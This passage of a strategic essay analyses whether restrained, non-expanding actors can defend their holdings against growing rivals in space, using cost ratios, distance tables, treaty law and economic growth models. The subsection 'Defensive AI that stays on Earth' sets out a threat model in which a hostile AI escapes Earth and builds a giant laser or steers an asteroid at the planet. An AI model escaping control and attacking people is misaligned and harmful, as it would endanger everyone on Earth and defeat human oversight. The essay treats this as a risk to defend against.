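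The critique calls Millidge's assumption of two equal, prepared galaxies circular and says that inequality is the normal case. This is partly right, because whether the defender survives depends on who has more stars. But the energy needed to launch a projectile and to deflect it does not, so defense takes little energy even when the galaxies are unequal.

Suppose k is 100 after accounting for sensors, missed shots and dispersal, and a civilization with one galaxy spends 1 percent of its output on defense. By the test k × D > A, it is safe only from attackers that can spend less than one galaxy's output on the war. A rival with 50 galaxies could reach that threshold with 2 percent of its output. Most of the rival's galaxies would be farther away than Andromeda, which would lengthen every delay, but it could still waste far more than the defender has.

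A gap in technology might matter more than a gap in size. One reader who replied to Wiblin's presentation asked what a civilization with a billion years' head start could do, and suggested that it could overwhelm any defense by sheer numbers. Millidge assumes that both sides are technologically mature, so the analysis doesn't apply to a civilization that meets its rival before reaching maturity itself.

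Another reader compared the analysis to early expectations that aircraft would be stable "boats in the sky". A theory of war in space built from lasers, rockets and bullets could turn out to be just as wrong. Readers mentioned wormholes as an example of a technology that could change the analysis. An attacker might send a probe carrying one end of a wormhole and then pour an army through it, which would cancel the defender's advantage in supply, but the defender could use wormholes to move its own forces just as quickly. Millidge excludes such technologies from the start and says the analysis can't be relied on if they exist. Nobody can say whether they would favor attackers or defenders, but whoever found them first would have an advantage until the other side had them too.

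He also leaves out hacking, except to note that he expects defense to win in the long run because cryptography favors it so heavily. He wrote that in 2025, before AI systems found the weaknesses of 2026. His expectation is about mature technology, so those discoveries don't refute it. But a network of sensors and lasers covering a galaxy would probably run much the same software throughout, and one flaw could blind the defender everywhere.

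### Vacuum decay and other chain reactions

None of these defenses works against vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of empty space. It would spread at almost the speed of light, so a habitat would have no warning and could not escape by moving at random. A very small actor could start it. For vacuum decay, k is practically zero, however well the defender has prepared.

Nobody knows whether it is possible. The commenter who expected defense to have the advantage guessed, from talking to well-informed people, that the chance of someone in our universe being able to bring it about was about 40 percent. Even a much lower chance would matter a great deal to a civilization that hoped to last for billions of years.

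In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg calls vacuum decay "only a local problem", because the universe is expanding and its most distant parts are moving away too fast for the collapse to catch them. A collapse that began now would still eventually reach everything within roughly 16 billion light-years, including every galaxy that people from Earth could ever settle.

Vacuum decay would gain nobody any resources, but someone might threaten to start it, or start it out of hatred or by accident. An actor that wanted to use its resources quickly would lose less from it than one saving them, such as the reflecting society. The only protection would be to stop everyone everywhere from starting it, and an actor that keeps to its own territory can't do that alone.

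Other possible chain reactions would do less damage. If an attacker could make a star explode or collapse a planet into a black hole, the attack would destroy that star system, but habitats far from any star might survive.

### How the balance changes with distance

Sandberg argues that war in space looks likely at some distances and unlikely at others. The same calculations for three distances show how large the differences are.

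| | Within a solar system (1 AU) | Between nearby stars (10 light-years) | Between nearby galaxies (2.5 million light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits** | 17 minutes | 20 years | 5 million years |
| **How far a target strays in that time if it changes speed by 100 meters per second** | 100 km | 63 million km | 1.7 light-years |
| **Width of the array that focuses a laser on a 300 km radius** | 30 cm | 190 km | 48 million km |
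| **Longest possible warning of a projectile at 0.9 of the speed of light** | 55 seconds | 1.1 years | 280,000 years |

Within a solar system, attackers have the advantage if they want to destroy rather than conquer. Sandberg notes that a missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive, which gives its target time to move. A laser takes minutes, and a mirror 90 meters wide could focus it on a spot 1 kilometer in radius from 1 AU away. At this range, a planet may be safer than a habitat because, as *Colder Wars* points out, people can dig hundreds of meters down and use the oceans to absorb heat. That protection ends once someone controls a Dyson swarm, because the Sun's full output could break up the Earth within days.

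Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in Earth orbit toward defense. This is convincing if the attacker has to shoot the satellites down one by one, but less so if it can set off a nuclear explosion or spread debris in their orbit.

Deterrence might also be weaker between planets than between countries. On Earth, a large nuclear war could damage the attacker's own climate and crops. *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* argues that Earth and Mars would share no such danger, so each would have more reason to strike first. Sandberg doubts that several hostile parties could share a solar system for long. A restrained actor in that position would need a secure way to retaliate or a common authority, because its defenses alone would probably not hold.

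Attack and defense are more evenly matched between nearby stars. Millidge thinks a dispersed and well-prepared defender still has a small advantage. Planets and Dyson swarms have no advantage against a serious attack, and a civilization like today's would be nearly helpless. Korhonen estimates that a telescope as good as Hubble might give 12 to 24 hours' warning of a large probe approaching at 12 percent of the speed of light. The probe would carry energy equivalent to about 145 gigatons of TNT, more than 20 times that of all the nuclear weapons on Earth.

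Dodging is also far harder at this distance. A habitat 10 light-years away must change its speed by nearly 500 meters per second every 20 years to dilute a beam carrying the Sun's whole output to the strength of ordinary sunlight. An engine with an exhaust speed of 100 kilometers per second would use up more than nine-tenths of the habitat's mass as propellant within 10,000 years. The habitat could avoid this by using sails or having lasers push it, but would then depend on more equipment that an enemy could hit. If the attacker had ten stars' output, the habitat would have to change its speed three times as much.

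Between galaxies, Millidge's conclusion holds despite the errors in his physics, and the critique agrees that it probably does. Some corrections strengthen it, since attackers need much larger lasers than he thought. The conclusion applies only to a civilization that has already dispersed. At still greater distances, attack becomes pointless and finally impossible, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies apart faster than any weapon could travel.

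Millidge expects whoever fills a galaxy to keep it, but he thinks two groups of settlers that reach one at about the same time may fight a short war over it. A restrained actor is unlikely to benefit from the intergalactic balance unless it holds a whole galaxy, or at least has no rivals inside its own. The reflecting society has 10 star systems, and once the expanding society has taken the other 90, the reflecting society's nearest possible enemy is a few light-years away.

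## Defenses that reach beyond one's own territory

With a possible enemy only a few light-years away, the reflecting society would want to spot an attack long before it arrived. Suppose its telescopes can detect a small projectile from one light-day away, about 170 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If the projectile travels at 90 percent of the speed of light, the society would have 2.7 hours of warning. Equally good sensors placed a light-year out would extend that to about 41 days. Covering every direction would take at least 530,000 sensors, all outside the territory they protect.

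Retaliatory forces are also safer away from home, which is why missile submarines hide in the open ocean. Interceptors work better the farther out they meet a threat. For example, a push of 2 centimeters per second is enough to make a comet miss the Earth if it is applied ten years before impact. With one year left, the push has to be 20 centimeters per second, and with one month left, 2.4 meters per second. But ten years before impact, a comet falling from the outer solar system is still beyond the orbit of Uranus, so the defender needs equipment that can reach it there.

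A defender can also stop a weapon before it is finished. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before it began operating, and around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. This kind of defense usually means using force inside another country, whereas sensors and submarines can stay in places nobody owns.

### Taking the sunlight without touching the collectors

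A society that runs on sunlight could lose its energy supply to a rival that builds collectors closer to the Sun, even if the rival never touches the society's own. Blocking light takes less material near the Sun. Compared with collectors at the Earth's distance, collectors at half that distance need a quarter of the area to catch the same share of the light, and collectors at a tenth of it need a hundredth.

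If the rival catches 90 percent of the light, the society keeps the other 10 percent and can try to use the rival's waste heat. If the rival is at half the Earth's distance from the Sun and the society is at the Earth's distance, simple engines could turn at most about 29 percent of that heat into work. People living on a planet would suffer from a much smaller loss of light, since losing 1 percent of its sunlight would eventually cool the Earth by 1 or 2 degrees Celsius.

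The society could build collectors even closer to the Sun, and the rival could do the same until heat stopped them both. A thin collector that absorbs all the light falling on it reaches about 60°C at the Earth's distance and about 770°C at a tenth of that distance, hot enough to melt aluminum. The best orbits would go to whoever had the most heat-resistant design, or to whoever started first, because a swarm that helps build itself can grow exponentially.

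A restrained actor has to decide whether its holdings include sunlight that hasn't reached its collectors yet. If they don't, a neighbor can take nearly all its energy without attacking, by building between the collectors and the Sun. Claiming that light means limiting what others build there, in space the actor doesn't own. An agreement to share the light would be safer. English law has a similar rule for houses, under which an owner whose window has had daylight for 20 years can often stop a neighbor from blocking it. Without an agreement, the actor could store hydrogen and run on fusion, which doesn't need sunlight.

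### Defensive AI that stays on Earth

Some writers on AI risk see a similar danger for AI systems that protect people from hostile ones. The companies, police forces and armies in charge of defensive AI might have no mandate to settle space. A hostile AI that escaped from Earth could use resources in space to build a laser with a beam wider than the planet, or to steer an asteroid into Earth. Defenders on Earth could neither stop such an attack nor recover from it, so they would need to control enough resources to beat any weapon built from the rest.

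The cost ratio shows how much that is. If all the resources within reach amount to T and the defender controls x, an attacker can gather at most T − x. If both can spend everything on the war, the defender is safe when k × x > T − x, which means

x > T / (1 + k).

At k = 1 the defender needs more than half of everything, and at k = 4 it needs more than a fifth. The reflecting society, with 10 of the 100 star systems, is safe from an attacker with the other 90 only if k is above 9.

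One reader replied that large structures in space are fragile, so defenders on Earth could wreck a giant laser with a cheap projectile. The answer was that a hostile AI could build its weapons farther away.

A better reply is that a newly escaped AI would start with almost nothing. If its industry starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, defenders with 1,000 units ready to use have about ten years to find it before it catches up, or about ten months if it doubles every month. They could not search well from Earth alone, because the Sun hides whatever is behind it, and collectors a few millimeters thick are almost invisible edge-on. Defenders with sensors throughout the solar system could leave the system's resources unused, but only if they also stopped everyone else from using those resources in secret.

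Militaries may not stay on Earth. In September 2026, US Air Force secretary Troy Meink said the country had weapons in orbit to defend its forces (Catalini 2026, *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons*). Deploying them is a much smaller step than building an industry among the asteroids, but it shows that at least one military already has a mandate beyond Earth.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

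Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a defense that works inside a rival's territory. They argue that a state with the only superintelligent AI might dominate all others, so its rivals would sabotage any attempt to build one. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

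The sabotage would escalate. A state would start by spying on the project and secretly tampering with it. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centers and, as a last resort, bomb them. To keep the threat credible, states would avoid hardening their data centers too much, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defenses against each other's missiles. Inspections could later replace some of the spying.

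Sabotage takes no territory, so an actor could use it and still be restrained. If the threat of sabotage worked, the actor could hold its rivals back instead of racing to keep up with them.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter states from pursuing AI dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses about as much by halting its project as it would if rivals sabotaged it. Suppose dominance is worth 100, the project costs 10, and sabotage succeeds with probability s. Pursuing the project is then worth 100 × (1 − s) − 10, so the threat deters a state only if s is above 90 percent. If successful sabotage also does 50 in other damage, the threat deters a state once s is above 60 percent.

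Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that sabotage may not be very reliable, because the victim can rebuild its data centers or move its work elsewhere. They also question whether a state would dare to try. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. AI also improves gradually, so there is no obvious moment to strike.

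Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the plan doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who did the sabotage. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which aim to prevent a threat from arising. They would treat fully autonomous AI research, in which huge numbers of AIs design the next generation, as a clear reason to act. They expect such research to produce superintelligence in months or years. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks, in which case rivals would have to act before the research began.

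Rivals would also have to detect the project early. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for countries to be willing to bomb data centers that broke an international moratorium. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that his proposal also needed a stage of AI progress that outsiders could detect and interrupt in time. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than supporters of deterrence admit.

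Better security could make the threat to attack AI projects more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if these projects became resistant to hackers and secret sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles. Rivals would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and letting it finish its project.

Others would rather build defenses at home. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint. Defending at home suits an actor that wants to stay out of other people's territory, but it fails if superintelligence lets its owner defeat any defense.

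### How outposts look to the neighbors

Goodman (2024), a US Space Force major, argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that equipment that protects satellites usually helps to attack them too. Frequent rocket launches let a country replace lost satellites, but also put weapons into orbit quickly. A satellite built to repair its owner's equipment could just as easily damage a rival's. When China's SJ-21 satellite towed a dead Chinese satellite out of the way, an American commander listed it among the capabilities that worried him. America's rivals have raised similar concerns about its X-37 space plane.

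Even telescopes can look threatening, because an attacker could use them to find satellites to hit. Goodman doubts that better tracking prevents surprise attacks, since a satellite that everyone can see may still carry a hidden weapon. His objection matters less a light-year from home, where anything heading inward at high speed is suspicious whatever it carries. But sensors at that distance could also map a neighbor's habitats, which is the first step in the attack Millidge describes.

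Outposts are also vulnerable. In 2008 the United States destroyed one of its own satellites, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with a missile shot that cost $40 million to $60 million. Goodman puts the ratio at 1 to 4 in the attacker's favor, but that compares the cost of the attack with the price of the satellite, not with spending on its defense. Owners of expensive sensors still have a reason to put interceptors beside them, but doing so makes the outpost look more like a preparation for attack.

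Meink refused to say what the American weapons can do, so other countries can't judge whether the weapons are defensive. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, suggested they might be jammers. She thinks the announcement may have been meant to deter attacks, but she told Smith that China and Russia might use it to justify their own weapons (*Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*, 2026).

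An actor can try to reassure its neighbors, but this gets harder as the actor grows stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A promise is hard to believe if the gain from breaking it would be enormous, or if new leaders might not want to keep it. Measures that make an attack very difficult or impossible are more convincing, if anyone can devise them. Rivals also need less reassurance when they aren't sure that dominance is possible. For outposts, unarmed sensors that can barely move should therefore be more reassuring than any statement of peaceful intent.

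### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

The main law on military activity in space is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Its 118 parties include the United States, Russia and China.

| | What the treaty forbids or requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons in space** | No nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or stationed elsewhere in space | Other weapons in orbit, and missiles that only pass through space |
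| **The Moon and other celestial bodies** | No military bases, fortifications, weapons tests or maneuvers | Military staff doing scientific or other peaceful work |
| **Territory** | No state may claim any part of space, even by using or occupying it | Using it, which every state is free to do |
| **Interference** | States must consult others before an activity that might cause harmful interference | Going ahead after consulting |
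| **Inspection** | Stations on celestial bodies must be open to other parties' visits, with notice and on a reciprocal basis | Satellites and stations in orbit |

Because the treaty repeatedly calls for peaceful use, some analysts conclude that it could ban all weapons in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. The United States evidently reads it more narrowly.

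The Outer Space Treaty suits an expansionist actor better than a restrained one. Any actor may use empty space but not reserve it, so a restrained actor has no legal way to keep a buffer around its holding. A rival that planned to shade the restrained actor's collectors would have to consult it first, but could then go ahead. The treaty also bans fortifications on the Moon but allows interceptors in orbit. This pushes defenders toward mobile weapons, which alarm their neighbors more than fortifications would. Any party can withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice.

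A 1979 agreement on the Moon puts celestial bodies under international control. Only 17 countries belonged to it in 2024, and none of them launches its own astronauts.

### Where defense becomes expansion

In 1864 the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, defended Russia's advance through Central Asia as necessary for security. He argued that Russia had to subdue the raiders on its border, but that doing so brought it new neighbors who also raided, and he admitted that the hardest thing was knowing where to stop. Russian troops took Tashkent the next year. Outposts in space could spread in the same way, because sensors need guards, which in turn need supplies. Doubling the warning time would take about four times as many sensors.

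To prevent this, a restrained actor needs a limit that outsiders can check and that separates protecting what it has from adding to it. It could place sensors outside its territory but build no industry there. If each of the 530,000 sensors weighed 1,000 tons, together they would use less than 1 percent of the material in a comet the size of Halley's, and they would add nothing to their owner's growth. But spare parts traveling a light-year at 1 percent of the speed of light would take 100 years to arrive, so the owner would want sensors that repair themselves with local material. Machines that can do this might also be able to copy themselves, and a neighbor would struggle to tell whether they were doing repairs or building industry.

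Neighbors could instead run the outposts together. Goodman counts 117 governments, companies and other bodies that share satellite-tracking data under an American-led agreement. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory, though the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Sharing reduces suspicion, but every partner learns where the gaps in coverage are, and a partner planning an attack could switch off the sensors it runs.

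A treaty could also keep a zone free of weapons and industry and let every side inspect it. The Antarctic Treaty, in force since 1961, bans military bases and lets its main members inspect any station at any time. It has lasted partly because Antarctica has had little that was profitable to take. The 1922 limits on fortifying Pacific islands covered more valuable territory and lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan withdrew.

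Inspectors have to find a forbidden factory before it grows too large to stop. If they visit every two years and the factory doubles every six months, it could grow to 16 times its original size before they find it. In a zone 10 light-years from home, their report would take another ten years to reach home, and by then the factory could be a million times larger again. The inspectors would need weapons and permission to use them without asking first, and whoever commanded the inspectors would control the zone.

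## How long a fixed holding lasts against a growing rival

A rival can outgrow a restrained actor's defenses without hiding a factory or breaking an agreement. The test for a safe holding, k × D > A, compares the two sides at one moment, but A rises as the rival's economy grows, while D stays the same unless the restrained actor gets richer or spends a larger share of its income on defense.

Suppose both sides start with equal incomes and always spend the same share of them on the contest. The rival grows by a fraction g each year and the restrained actor doesn't grow. After t years the rival can spend (1 + g)^t times as much, so the holding stops being safe when (1 + g)^t reaches k. Taking logarithms gives

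t = ln(k) / ln(1 + g).

| k | Years of safety at 3% growth | At 30% growth | At 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 78 | 9 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 156 | 18 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 234 | 26 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 467 | 53 | 20 |

Each tenfold improvement in k adds the same number of years, 78 at 3 percent growth and about 9 at 30 percent. If the restrained actor raises its defense spending from 5 to 20 percent of income while the rival stays at 5 percent, the effect is like multiplying k by four. That adds 47 years at 3 percent growth but only 5 at 30 percent, and the actor can't keep quadrupling its spending.

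Durable defenses help somewhat more. If nothing either side builds wears out, the restrained actor's fortifications accumulate. At k = 10 they last about 123 years against 3 percent growth and 14 years against 30 percent. They still fail eventually, because the restrained actor adds a fixed amount to its stock each year while the rival adds an increasing amount.

The decline in a restrained actor's security is easy to overlook at first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures an actor's security as its own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a weight, ψ. If ψ is 1/k, security reaches zero when the rival has k times the actor's capability, which is when the holding stops being safe. If k is 10 and both sides start with a capability of 1, the restrained actor's security is 0.9. The rival's first doubling lowers it to 0.8, the second to 0.6 and the third to 0.2.

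### Growing at home

A restrained actor can also grow within its borders. If it grows at a rate h, it is safe for ln(k) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h)) years. At k = 10, a holder that grows at 2 percent a year against a rival's 3 percent is safe for 236 years, compared with 78 if it doesn't grow. A holder that matches its rival's growth is safe for as long as it can continue to do so.

How long an actor with a fixed holding can keep up with a growing rival depends on what lies inside its borders. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year. The Earth receives about 8,600 times as much energy as sunlight. By their formula, energy demand growing at 3 percent a year would equal all of that sunlight in about 300 years. They think AI could raise the growth of electricity use to 15 percent a year, and if energy demand grew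 at that rate, it would take about 60 years.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) calculated in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* that if energy use keeps following its historical trend, by about 2400 either the Earth would be some 12 degrees Celsius warmer or solar collectors would have to cover an unreasonably large part of it.

An actor that holds a whole star system has far more room to grow. If its energy use started at humanity's current level and grew 3 percent a year, it would need the Sun's full output after about 1,000 years. The reflecting society could therefore match its rival's growth for a long time without taking another star.

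Better technology lets an actor with a fixed holding do more with the same energy, but only up to a limit. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2020) quotes a calculation that computers improving at the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend of rapid doubling in computing power, would reach the physical limit for a one-kilogram machine in 250 years. Once both sides reach such limits, the one with more territory has the larger economy.

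### Growth that speeds up

The formula assumes that the rival's growth rate is constant. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the rate might keep rising once AI can do any work a person can, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). A country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much. He also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

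Davidson illustrates accelerating growth with a hyperbolic curve. For an economy that starts at size 1 and grows at 3 percent in the beginning, the curve is

Y(t) = 1 / (1 − 0.03 × t).

This economy is 10 times its original size after 30 years and 1,000 times after a little over 33. Raising k from 10 to 1,000 therefore gains the restrained actor about three years, compared with 156 under steady growth. The curve goes to infinity soon afterwards, so it can describe an economy only until some physical limit slows growth.

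Growing at home may not keep a holder safe from such a rival. Suppose two countries follow the same accelerating growth path, but one starts 50 percent larger. At 3 percent growth, the larger country is about 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the larger country's economy is 128 times the size of the smaller one's. With k at 100, the smaller country would no longer be safe.

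A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow all the others if they trade with one another, because they then grow as a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter, and together with its allies it already produces slightly more than half. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70 percent. However, Britain's rise took four centuries.

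The leading country would also have to give up some trade, and no country can make everything it needs. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. If economies were doubling every year or faster, a leader might accept that loss because it would soon recover. He is less sure about another obstacle, that laggards may copy the leader's technology. He concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to prevent this.

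Members of a winning bloc might also fear being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal actors can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear.

A restrained actor can join a trading bloc, since trading doesn't require taking territory. It is most vulnerable if it stays outside the largest bloc or if the other members can expel it.

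In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that with a six-month lead, even a small country such as Israel might outgrow everyone else. If AI made progress 100 times faster, six months would bring as much progress as 50 years at the normal pace. Davidson answered that the leader would need help from established companies such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the second-place country. Other governments could also tax the new factories on their soil. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could get around ASML by stealing its data, buying the company or hiring away its suppliers. He added that money would not buy a share of space if the leader refused to sell the necessary technology.

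Much of their disagreement is about how fast factories and robots can make more of themselves. If they double once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader only 1.4 times as large as a follower on the same path. If they double every three months, the leader is 4 times as large, and if they double every month, 64 times. Only the last of these leads is large enough to overcome a k of 10. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, but later found faster growth more plausible.

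### When a lead feeds on itself

A small lead can become a huge one even without hyperbolic growth. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models a leading bloc and a following one that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The follower closes part of the gap by copying the leader.

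When hardware is plentiful and AI doesn't directly speed up its own development, the lead grows if

β × ρ > λx × λz.

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI increases its use. The two λ terms are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise change, and both are negative when the follower is catching up. If each gap would otherwise shrink at a rate of 20 percent a year, the right side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09, so the lead still grows. The lead also grows if λx is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the quality gap faster than copying narrows it.

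Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. Depending on the head start and on how quickly investment responded, the lead eventually faded in 20 to 24 percent of the simulations. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years, but the gap was still widening.

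A difference in growth of about 26 percentage points a year produces a hundredfold gap in 20 years, enough to overcome a k of 100. According to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to reach that gap was about 10 years when AI sped up its own development and 14.5 years when it didn't.

These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 and so assumed a self-reinforcing lead at the start of more than 60 percent of the simulations. The model also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers and leaves out alliances and war. Its equations let a gap widen forever, though Sytsma notes that it would level off at some very large size if followers caught up faster the further behind they fell.

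The follower could respond without taking territory, by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. When the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, the strongest restrictions still prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-accelerating AI, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. Weaker restrictions imposed earlier tended to work better than strong ones imposed late. A restrained actor can use this method only if it controls something the leader needs.

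### A head start around the Sun

A restrained actor that stays on Earth could fall furthest behind a rival that expands into the Solar System. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. A rival that began with energy equal to all of the Earth's sunlight and doubled its supply every year could have the Sun's whole output in 31 years. No value of k in the table would protect an actor that stayed on Earth.

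Collectors in a Dyson swarm can power the mining and manufacturing that produce more collectors. According to an estimate posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first builder's collector area would grow about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five. If the first builder invested $500 million, a second that started four years later would need $40 billion to catch up immediately. If the second builder instead started small and stayed behind, the first would have roughly five times as much energy near the end of construction, after about 36 years. A defender with k at 10 could survive that gap, but only by building its own swarm, which means taking unclaimed resources. It might also lose sunlight to collectors closer to the Sun.

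The timing is very uncertain. The post's range of 20 to 60 years for a full swarm is a personal judgment based partly on unpublished modeling. One commenter thought it could happen much sooner, since a billion-kilogram colony that doubled every month would match the mass of Mercury in about four years. The same commenter doubted that anyone would get a long head start, because every country with self-copying factories would race to use them. Another commenter compared today's research on space mining to a medieval blacksmith's shop, and the factories a swarm needs to a modern battery plant. Closing that gap quickly would take a program larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

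### Growth by settling other stars

Growth slows down once it depends on reaching new stars. For the volume of a sphere of settled space to grow by a fraction r each year, its radius must grow by a fraction of about r/3, so the frontier has to move faster as the sphere gets larger. The frontier would have to move at the speed of light when the radius reached 3/r light-years, which is 100 light-years at 3 percent annual growth and 10 at 30 percent.

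*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) models an ambitious civilization as a sphere expanding at a steady fraction of the speed of light, so its volume can grow at most with the cube of time. Beyond a certain speed, faster ships become so much harder to launch that different civilizations would probably reach similar top speeds, and a rival would gain little by trying harder.

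Under cubic growth, a rival has grown a thousandfold when it reaches ten times its starting age. A rival that has been expanding for 1,000 years therefore needs another 9,000 to use up a k of 1,000, and about 1,150 to use up a k of 10. The wait may be longer inside a galaxy. The Milky Way's main disk is only about 1,000 light-years thick, so a larger territory can spread mostly sideways. Its volume then grows with the square of time, and a thousandfold gain comes at about 32 times the starting age.

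Distance also limits what can reach the defender. Suppose the rival starts next door and its weapons travel as fast as its settlers. A weapon from a system settled in year 500 can't reach the defender before year 1,000. By then, only systems within half the rival's radius, an eighth of its volume, can have contributed to an attack. The rival can still make weapons from different systems arrive together by launching from the most distant ones first.

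A rival can double many times before it reaches these limits. A k of 1,000 fails after only ten doublings, which a rival can complete inside its own star systems before it has to settle many others. Physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, whom Vinding quotes, calculated that no civilization can keep doubling its processing power for more than 600 years, even if it settles space at the speed of light. At the pace of Moore's law, 600 years is enough time for hundreds of doublings.

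A defender can't count on the rival collapsing when its growth has to slow. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes a theory that a civilization reaching the light-speed limit either collapses or agrees to stop growing so fast. But at 3 percent growth, the rival would have thousands of stars in its territory by then and could attack before it collapsed.

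A rival that keeps growing exponentially will therefore overcome any fixed k eventually, and one whose growth accelerates will do so with much less warning. A rival growing cubically can take thousands or millions of years, and one that stops growing may never succeed. The reflecting society's rival stops at 90 star systems, so a k above 9 protects the society indefinitely, provided it develops its own systems as fully as the rival does. At k = 5, with the rival doubling every thousand years, the society would be safe for about 2,300 years. A defense like the fully manned border in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would also hold.

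The most dangerous period for a restrained actor is probably early on, when its rival is still multiplying factories rather than waiting for ships to reach distant stars. To get through that period, the actor has to keep its own economy growing nearly as fast as its rival's. An actor confined to one planet will run out of room to grow long before a rival that is free to use the Sun.

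## Whether a non-expanding actor can keep up in technology

The estimates of how long a holding lasts assume that both sides have equally good equipment. If better technology makes each unit of the attacker's spending worth m units of the defender's, a holding is safe only when

k × D > m × A.

The reflecting society needs k above 9 when technology is equal, and above 18 if its rival's weapons are twice as effective for the same cost.

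A large technology gap can do more damage than a multiplier suggests. In early 1991 Iraq had a big army dug into Kuwait, which should have favored the defender. After more than five weeks of bombing, coalition tanks attacked with sights that worked through darkness and smoke, and often hit Iraqi tanks whose crews never saw them. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Technology alone doesn't explain the result, which Biddle also blamed on Iraqi mistakes. Still, a cost ratio measured between armies that can see each other is a poor guide to a battle in which only one can.

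### What research needs

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

new ideas per year = c × L^λ × I^φ.

I is the stock of existing ideas, L is research effort and c is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the output, because researchers duplicate each other's work. A negative φ means that earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

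Whenever φ is below 1, technology grows more and more slowly unless research effort keeps growing. This disadvantages an actor whose economy has stopped growing, but diminishing returns also limit a bigger rival's lead. If two isolated actors keep their research efforts in a fixed ratio for long enough, the ratio of their ideas approaches the ratio of their efforts raised to the power λ / (1 − φ). If λ is 1 and φ is −1, nine times the effort eventually produces three times the ideas. If weapons improve in proportion to ideas, m is 3, and the reflecting society needs k above 27 instead of 9.

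Research depends on computing power as well as people. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for research. An actor with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute would progress about 35 percent as fast, and would need 6.6 times as many researchers to keep up. AI systems can supply the extra labor, but they also run on chips. An actor with a tenth of both the leader's labor and its compute would progress a tenth as fast.

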